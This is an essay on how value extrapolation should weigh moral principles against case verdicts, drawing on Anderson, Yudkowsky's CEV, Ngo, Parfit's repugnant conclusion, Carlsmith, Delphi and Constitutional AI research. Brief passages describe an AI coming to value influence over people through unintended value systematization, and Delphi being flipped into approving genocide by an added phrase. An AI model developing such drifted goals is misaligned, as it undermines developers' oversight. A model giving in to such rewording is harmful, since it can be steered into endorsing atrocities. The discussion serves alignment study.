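Twain wrote Huck's story some twenty years after the United States abolished slavery, and he could decide what Huck would feel. Elizabeth Anderson looks at what changed real people's minds. In "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress" (2014), a lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, she argues that moral argument alone is a poor way to correct people who benefit from an injustice, because power makes it easy for them to mistake what they want for what is right. Christians had long known the golden rule, but those who defended slavery had found ways to square it with the rule.

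Anderson gives much of the credit to what she calls *contention*, in which people press their claims in ways that others can't easily ignore. British campaigners organised mass petitions and refused to buy sugar that slaves had grown, and enslaved people rebelled. She also treats emancipation as an experiment. Slavery's defenders had predicted that freed people would be idle and violent. After Britain freed the slaves in its colonies in the 1830s, people could compare these predictions with what happened.

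Her account doesn't favour mere contact with cases either. Slaveholders saw enslaved people every day, and most went on thinking that slavery was right. Thomas Clarkson, by contrast, started with a general question when he entered a Cambridge essay competition in 1785 on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted to win the prize, but what he read about the slave trade distressed him so much that he spent much of his life campaigning against it. The principle and the cases together seem to have moved him to act, and unlike the slaveholders, he had no money at stake.

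If Anderson is right, someone who wants to test a verdict or a principle should find out whether the people it affects have been able to object. But a campaign's success in changing minds doesn't by itself show that the change was justified, since people have also organised petitions and boycotts for bad causes.

### Choosing the examples afterwards

All these examples have a selection problem. Writers choose them already knowing which side they now think was right, and some kinds of success are easier to remember. Suppose that in 100 past conflicts between a principle and a verdict, each was right 50 times. Historians might record 40 of the cases in which the principle was right, because those led to famous reforms, but only 10 of the cases in which the verdict was right, because someone ignored a bad argument and nothing happened. Principles would then seem right 80 per cent of the time.

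The same episode can also count for either side, depending on how someone describes it.

| Episode | As a failure of verdicts | As a failure of principles |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against sex between men | People trusted their disgust | People believed that unnatural acts are wrong |
| Slavery | Buyers saw nothing wrong with a particular sale | Buyers believed in the rights of owners |
| Himmler's speech | He judged that these killings were right | He let a racial doctrine overrule pity |

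A fairer test would start with a list of conflicts made by someone who didn't know how they ended. Someone could make such a list today, including the dispute over eating meat, and leave it for people to score a century from now. But those scorers would have to rely on their own moral views, and if those views had got worse, they would count some mistakes as progress.

Historical examples can still refute an extreme policy for anyone sure enough about the examples. If Bentham was right about the law, people shouldn't always keep a widely shared verdict that conflicts with a principle. If Himmler was wrong about the killings, people shouldn't always let a principle overrule their horror at a particular act. Neither example shows how often verdicts or principles are wrong.

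## How much weight value extrapolation should give to verdicts

Neither principles nor verdicts should always take priority, so value extrapolation needs a policy for when they conflict. The best-known proposal for value extrapolation comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a very powerful AI system should try to do.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

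Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI system to work out the volition of all humanity in a similar way. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together for longer. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed, giving strong, settled wishes more weight than weak or confused ones. A clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a confused one held by 60 per cent.

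Such a prediction can go wrong in several ways. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for unpredictability, as when someone could easily end up wanting either of two things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. As these increase, the system should become much more reluctant to act on a "yes", but should still act on a "no". Suppose that people's distant and much wiser selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

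In another of Yudkowsky's examples, one of Fred's principles conflicts with one of his verdicts. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. In fact, he simply hates Steve and has invented the rest, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

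The principle prevails over Fred's verdict here, partly because there is a good debunking explanation of the verdict and partly because Fred himself hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Someone who refuses to hang the sheriff's prisoner may have no motive that she would disown and no wish to become a person who would find the hanging easier, so Fred's example doesn't show how value extrapolation should treat her verdict.

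Every extrapolation procedure has to handle people like her. It can keep her principle, keep her verdict or change both a little. It can also leave her views inconsistent, or wait for her to make up her mind, but then it needs a rule for what happens in the meantime. Predicting what she would conclude after reflection doesn't avoid the choice either. Her conclusion may depend on which case she considers first, as the philosophers' ratings did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's research. It may also depend on how long she reflects and whom she talks to, and the procedure's designer has to decide all of these things for her.

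Yudkowsky would leave as much of this as possible to the extrapolated people, who could rewrite the procedure if they disliked it. But programmers would have to write the first version, and he accepts that different first versions might lead to different stable results. Yudkowsky also called the essay obsolete when he published it, and he already thought its rules about agreement might not belong in the first version.

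Yudkowsky's proposal contains one strong argument for including verdicts among the inputs. He scorned plans to give an AI system a short list of moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so even a list that captured ten of them perfectly would leave out the rest, and the system might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. People's reactions to particular outcomes contain information about their values that nobody has managed to write down. But Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation procedure to discover which of today's normal practices people will later regard as crimes, as many now regard racial segregation, and it could not do that if it held every present verdict fixed.

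### Simplicity against conservatism

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) defines its title term as the process of coming to treat earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists similarly came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists trade off a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. Ngo thinks people trade off simplicity in their values against *conservatism*, which means preserving the values and goals they already have.

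Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but end up caring mainly about welfare, which covers many but not all of those intuitions. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. Hardly anyone feels a comparable urge to systematize their taste in food. Ngo thinks utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

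Ngo mainly worries that AI systems might systematize their values in ways their developers didn't intend. For example, a system that values appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. Ngo also suggests that a system trained to be obedient and moral might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting, which is close to what Yudkowsky proposed.

One commenter on the post asked why anybody would systematize their values. Suppose a woman values three things for their own sake, and someone points out a simple value that would generate all three. The commenter argued that she would still have no reason to care about the simple value instead. She might use it as a shortcut, but she would check its results against the three things she values. Ngo replied that her original values are less definite than she thinks. They may not settle what to do when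 two of them clash, or what counts as lying. If she keeps her values as they are, these gaps remain, but simplifying them may lose part of what she cared about.

Another commenter suggested that she could deal with clashes between rules by deciding which to follow in each situation, as chess players learn more and more exceptions to the rules they started with. The members of the National Commission did much the same.

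Ngo's point about gaps is good, though it supports only part of what systematizers usually want. A simple principle can tell someone what to do where she has no verdict, but that isn't yet a reason to let it overrule a verdict she has. She can use the principle to fill the gaps and keep her firm verdicts, although her values then become harder to state.

### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made a problem of this kind central to population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. The *repugnant conclusion* is that for any population of people with excellent lives, there could be a much larger population that is better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

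Suppose Priya accepts the *total principle*, that one population is better than another if it contains more welfare in total. The principle explains why curing two sick people is better than curing one, and why giving someone two happy years is better than giving them one. She then compares two worlds, where a life with a welfare of 0 would be neither good nor bad for the person living it.

World A: 1 million people × 100 = 100 million

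World Z: 200 million people × 1 = 200 million

The total principle implies that World Z is better. Priya is sure that World A is.

A systematizing procedure selects World Z. Priya keeps a short principle that explains many of her other verdicts, but she has to give up her verdict on this case and endlessly many similar ones. Ten billion people at 0.02 also have a total of 200 million, and a large enough population can beat World A however little its members have to live for.

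A conservative procedure returns World A, and Priya has to give up the total principle as a claim about all populations. She could keep it for ordinary cases and make an exception for lives barely worth living, but then she has to say where the exception starts. If 200 million people at 60 are better than one million at 100, and 200 million at 1 are worse, the ranking has to change somewhere between 60 and 1, and her verdicts may not determine where.

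Michael Huemer, who gives most weight to formal principles, argues in "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008) that Priya would have to give up more than this. He adds an intermediate world, A+. With numbers chosen to fit Priya's example, it contains the million people from World A, now at 101, and another 199 million at 0.4.

1. World A+ is better than World A, since everyone in World A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
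2. World Z is better than World A+, since it gives the same 200 million people more welfare in total and on average, and shares it equally.
3. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

The total principle does not appear in these premises. The table shows how it and two well-known rivals score the three worlds. The *average principle* ranks populations by average welfare. A *critical-level principle* subtracts a fixed amount, here 5, from each person's welfare before adding up the results.

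| | World A | World A+ | World Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 million | 180.6 million | 200 million |
| Average | 100 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Critical level of 5 | 95 million | −819.4 million | −800 million |

Both rival principles rank World A best, as Priya does, because Huemer's first premise is false on each of them. But they also have the unpleasant consequence that adding one person in agony can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. On the average principle, adding one person in agony, at −100, would lower World A's average to about 99.9998, while adding 1,000 people with good lives at 50 would lower it to about 99.95. On the critical-level principle, adding one person at −100 would lower the total by 105, while adding 200 people at 4 would lower it by 200.

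Priya can still answer Huemer in Moore's way if she is surer about World A than about his three premises taken together, so Huemer also tries to debunk her verdict. He argues that people tend to imagine themselves living in one world or the other, and they would choose World A for themselves. He also argues that people have a poor grasp of large numbers, so 200 million people don't seem like many more than one million.

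Priya can test the explanation about large numbers by using small ones. Ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000, and 2,000 people at 1 have a total of 2,000. If she still thinks the ten are better, trouble with large numbers probably didn't produce her verdict. She might still be imagining which life she would rather have, and that is harder to rule out.

In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 other researchers published a joint statement, "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?", which is a rare attempt by specialists to agree on how much weight a single verdict should get. They agreed that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding this conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics. They did not declare the conclusion true. Since they chose to sign, they aren't a random sample of the field, but the difficulties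 with the average and critical-level principles give anyone some reason to agree with them.

Yudkowsky's rule about "yes" and "no" would allow an AI system to act cautiously before anyone had settled the matter. Turning a world like A into one like Z would be a drastic and specific change, so the system would need overwhelming agreement before trying it. Most people today would reject the change even after a careful explanation. The rule seems sensible, but it works only where leaving things alone is an option. A government that has to choose between two policies with different effects on future population can't wait for agreement.

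### What would count as a mistake

So far, the case for overruling Priya has assumed that her verdict could be wrong. If there are moral facts about which world is better, it could be, and her verdict is a noisy measurement of those facts. Its weight should then depend on how accurate it is, as in Maya's example.

Other philosophers think that nothing is valuable independently of what people care about. Joe Carlsmith's essay "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021) discusses what he calls *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if an idealized version of that person would value it. Carlsmith says this has been something like his best guess, but he finds serious problems in it. If the view is true, an extrapolation that overrules Priya's verdict may be replacing her values rather than correcting them.

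The table compares the two views on several ways in which a verdict might go wrong.

| What happened | If there are moral facts | If her attitudes make her values |
|---|---|---|
| She was tired and would answer differently tomorrow | The verdict is unreliable | The verdict is an unreliable sign of what she values |
| She had a fact wrong, as Fred did | The verdict is unreliable | The verdict is a mistake by her own standards |
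| It came from a bias that she disowns | The verdict is unreliable | It is a mistake if her wish to lose the bias takes priority |
| It came from a bias that she is content with | The verdict is unreliable | It is no mistake |
| It conflicts with a simple principle | This is some evidence of a mistake | It is a mistake only if she cares more about the principle |

The first row matters because people waver, as they did about who should get the kidney. Even if Priya's attitudes determine her values, the answer she gives on one afternoon is only a measurement of those attitudes. On either view, then, an extrapolation can average out random variation in her answers, but this reasoning doesn't justify removing a verdict that she gives every time.

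The last row affects the argument from overfitting. Carlsmith asks why the scientist's preference for simplicity should apply to a subject with no independent truth to find. If Priya steadily cares about many unrelated things, her values are complicated, and an accurate description of them will be too. She might still want simpler values, but then simplicity is one of the things she cares about, and she has to weigh it against the others.

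One of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, holds three conflicting beliefs much like those about the pond and the envelope. If he had to give one up, he would give up the belief that the two cases have no relevant difference. Singer would say that Giovanni has made a serious moral mistake. An idealizing subjectivist can say so only if something about Giovanni himself makes a different answer the right one for him.

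Consulting a version of himself who knows everything may not help Giovanni. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls him "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. He can't explain the appeal, except that it is a bit like happiness, and he warns that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The distance between the two, in Yudkowsky's terms, is enormous, and Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

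More information doesn't settle how to weigh a verdict against a principle either. If facts alone can't tell someone what to want for its own sake, all the facts can't. The designer might use whatever weights the person favours. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and it isn't obvious why her opinions about method should overrule her opinions about drowning children. The designer might instead use the weights she would favour after reflection, but many procedures would pass this test. One that gave simplicity great weight could easily lead Priya to approve of simplicity, just as successful brainwashing might lead its victim to approve of having been brainwashed.

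Carlsmith considers the hope that all reasonable procedures reach the same conclusions, and the milder hope that they agree about some things. He ends by suggesting that people can't leave the whole matter to a hypothetical self and at some point have to decide what to care about. For an extrapolation, this is a reason to run several procedures with different weights and look for results they all share. "Fred should get box B" would probably be one of these, but the ranking of World A and World Z would not.

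### Coherent but monstrous

Philosophers who believe in moral facts have a different worry about where extrapolation starts. In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who is convinced that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He holds this belief calmly and adjusts his principles and verdicts to one another without error. Kelly and McGrath think he could reach a perfect reflective equilibrium and still have no good reason to believe what he does.

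Their objection is itself a Moorean response, because it relies on its being more credible that this man's belief is unreasonable than that any method which approves of it is enough to justify a moral belief. Neither way of weighting verdicts reliably helps him. A conservative procedure would preserve the belief, while a systematizing one might remove it as an outlier if the rest of his views were humane. If his other views were just as bad, systematizing them would make him more consistently dangerous.

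Reflective equilibrium may have a built-in safeguard against recommending a society of constant slaughter. Rawls's considered judgments have to be calm ones, so if nobody can reflect calmly in a society full of terror, a user of the method has a reason not to recommend one. But this wouldn't exclude a society with a killing every few years, where people could still reflect calmly most of the time.

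Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would drop Rawls's conditions on starting judgments. They think the method works better if people bring in even their distorted judgments and let the process of adjustment deal with them. This is reasonable for a judgment made in anger, because the person probably has other judgments that will show that it is distorted. But it depends on her having those other judgments, and Kelly and McGrath can describe someone who doesn't.

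An idealizing subjectivist has to accept that killing at random may be what matters relative to this man, though other people would still have good reason to stop him. Yudkowsky's version extrapolates everyone's wishes together, so other people's strong opposition would outweigh his wishes. This protects the world from one such man, but if most people's starting points were bad enough, their extrapolated wishes could agree on something monstrous.

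### Systems that learn from verdicts

Developers have built AI systems that generalize from moral verdicts or from written principles. Most are designed to match what people think now or what a document requires, so they don't extrapolate values in Yudkowsky's sense, but they show how much a system can learn from each kind of input.

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments about everyday situations. It learned to judge situations that weren't among those examples. Without being given a principle about bears, it judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that killing a bear to please your child is wrong. When the researchers tested it on new examples, people agreed with roughly nine in ten of its judgments.

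Members of the public soon found serious errors in Delphi's verdicts. Adding "if it makes everybody happy" to a question could turn its disapproval into approval, even when the question was about genocide. Delphi seems to have overgeneralized after learning that this phrase usually makes an act better, which is true of most acts people ask about. Critics of premise 1 suspect utilitarians of the same mistake, so learning from verdicts does not prevent it.

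A journal version, "Investigating Machine Moral Reasoning through the Delphi Experiment" (2025), describes the system more modestly, as predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States. It reports that Delphi generalizes better than ordinary language models of its time but has limited coverage of other cultures and reproduces common biases. The researchers took their approach from Rawls's early work, which started from the judgments of competent people. They also tested a hybrid that combined Delphi's verdicts with general moral constraints, so they didn't think verdicts were enough either.

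Delphi's accuracy is evidence that ordinary moral verdicts have a pattern a machine can learn, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. It isn't evidence about whether the verdicts are right. An equally accurate system trained on judgments from England in 1785 would have condemned sex between men.

In *Case Repositories* (2023), K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed a more deliberate use of cases. They would collect questions people might ask an AI system in a field such as law, and ask experts which features of a question matter. A language model would then vary those features to produce new cases, and members of the public would judge them. Developers could use the judgments as precedents, much as a casuist uses paradigms.

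The repository has an advantage over Delphi, because people can look up the precedent behind an answer and dispute it. But the experts' list of relevant features partly functions as a set of principles, because it limits which differences between cases the public can judge. If no expert lists the user's immigration status as relevant to a legal question, the repository won't contain pairs of cases that differ only in that respect, and the public won't get the chance to say that it matters.

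### Systems that learn from principles

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the results. The principles stay the same throughout training. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, wanted models that could apply principles they had never seen. Their models draft an answer, check it against each principle they are given, and then revise or keep it. The researchers kept changing the set of principles during training so that the models had to learn how to apply principles in general.

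They then tested five models on new principles. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with those of untrained models that had received the principles only as instructions, and picked the trained models' answers as conforming better 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement carried over to medicine and finance, but results there were weaker, and one trained model did no better than chance in one comparison.

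So models can learn to follow principles as a general skill that transfers to principles from other fields. The test measured how well models conformed to whatever principles the researchers supplied. If the researchers had supplied the total principle, a model would have earned full marks for telling Priya that World Z is better.

Even conformity to principles is partly a matter of judgment. Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to check the comparisons, all using the same principles. They disagreed about what the principles required, and an individual agreed with the majority of the others only 52 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the subject.

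Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. A principle such as "avoid harm" leaves open which features of a case matter and how much weight avoiding harm has against "be helpful". Razeghi cites work by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who examined the comparisons that developers use to train language models. In some comparisons all the principles favoured the same answer, but in a large share they conflicted or favoured neither, so the person or model choosing an answer had to use discretion. Annotators sometimes rejected an answer that all the principles supported.

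A developer who says that a system follows ten published principles may therefore be leaving out the judgments that largely determined how it behaves. Buyl and colleagues call this "alignment-washing". Razeghi's argument is also a problem for a methodist, who wants to correct verdicts with principles. If applying a principle to a case takes a verdict-like judgment, the correction is only as good as that judgment. This applies less to principles that need little interpretation. Once the numbers are given in Priya's example, the total principle leaves nothing to interpret, which is why it can conflict so sharply with her verdict.

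More specific principles might reduce the need for discretion. Asscher and Musolesi (2026) point out in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* that most published principles for AI, such as justice and well-being, are too broad to guide a lawyer, doctor or translator. Professions have worked out narrower ones. A lawyer may take her client's side in a way that would be unfair in a friend, and a doctor may ask intrusive questions. But professional principles also conflict with each other and with general morality, and Asscher and Musolesi accept that choosing between them is partly subjective.

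Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes using cases and principles to correct each other. Brophy thinks Constitutional AI already resembles reflective equilibrium because a model repeatedly adjusts its answers to fit its principles, but the principles aren't adjusted to fit judgments about cases. When a principle leads to an answer that people firmly reject on reflection, Brophy thinks developers should sometimes change the principle. Brophy would also use *background theories*, such as findings from psychology about which judgments depend on the wording of a question, to help decide whether to change the principle or the judgment.

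This fits the experimental evidence better than trusting only one source. Developers have a reason to keep the principle if people reverse their verdict when someone rewords the question, and to revise it if the verdict is stable and people of many backgrounds share it. Brophy accepts that the process could reach several equilibria, and would choose between them by comparing how much they explain and how well they fit with other knowledge. This comparison helps more if there are moral facts, for the reason Carlsmith gives.

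Some models already have limits on which principles they follow. In a safety test, Bell and colleagues took models that had learned to follow unfamiliar principles and gave them principles that called for harmful answers. The models complied with harmful requests in well under 1 per cent of cases, about as rarely as models without that training. The models' developers had earlier trained them to refuse such requests, and no principle in the instructions was enough to overturn this. These refusals are much like a Moorean's firmest verdicts, which she keeps when a principle conflicts with them. But the developers chose which refusals to protect, and worse developers could train a model to keep worse refusals just as firmly.
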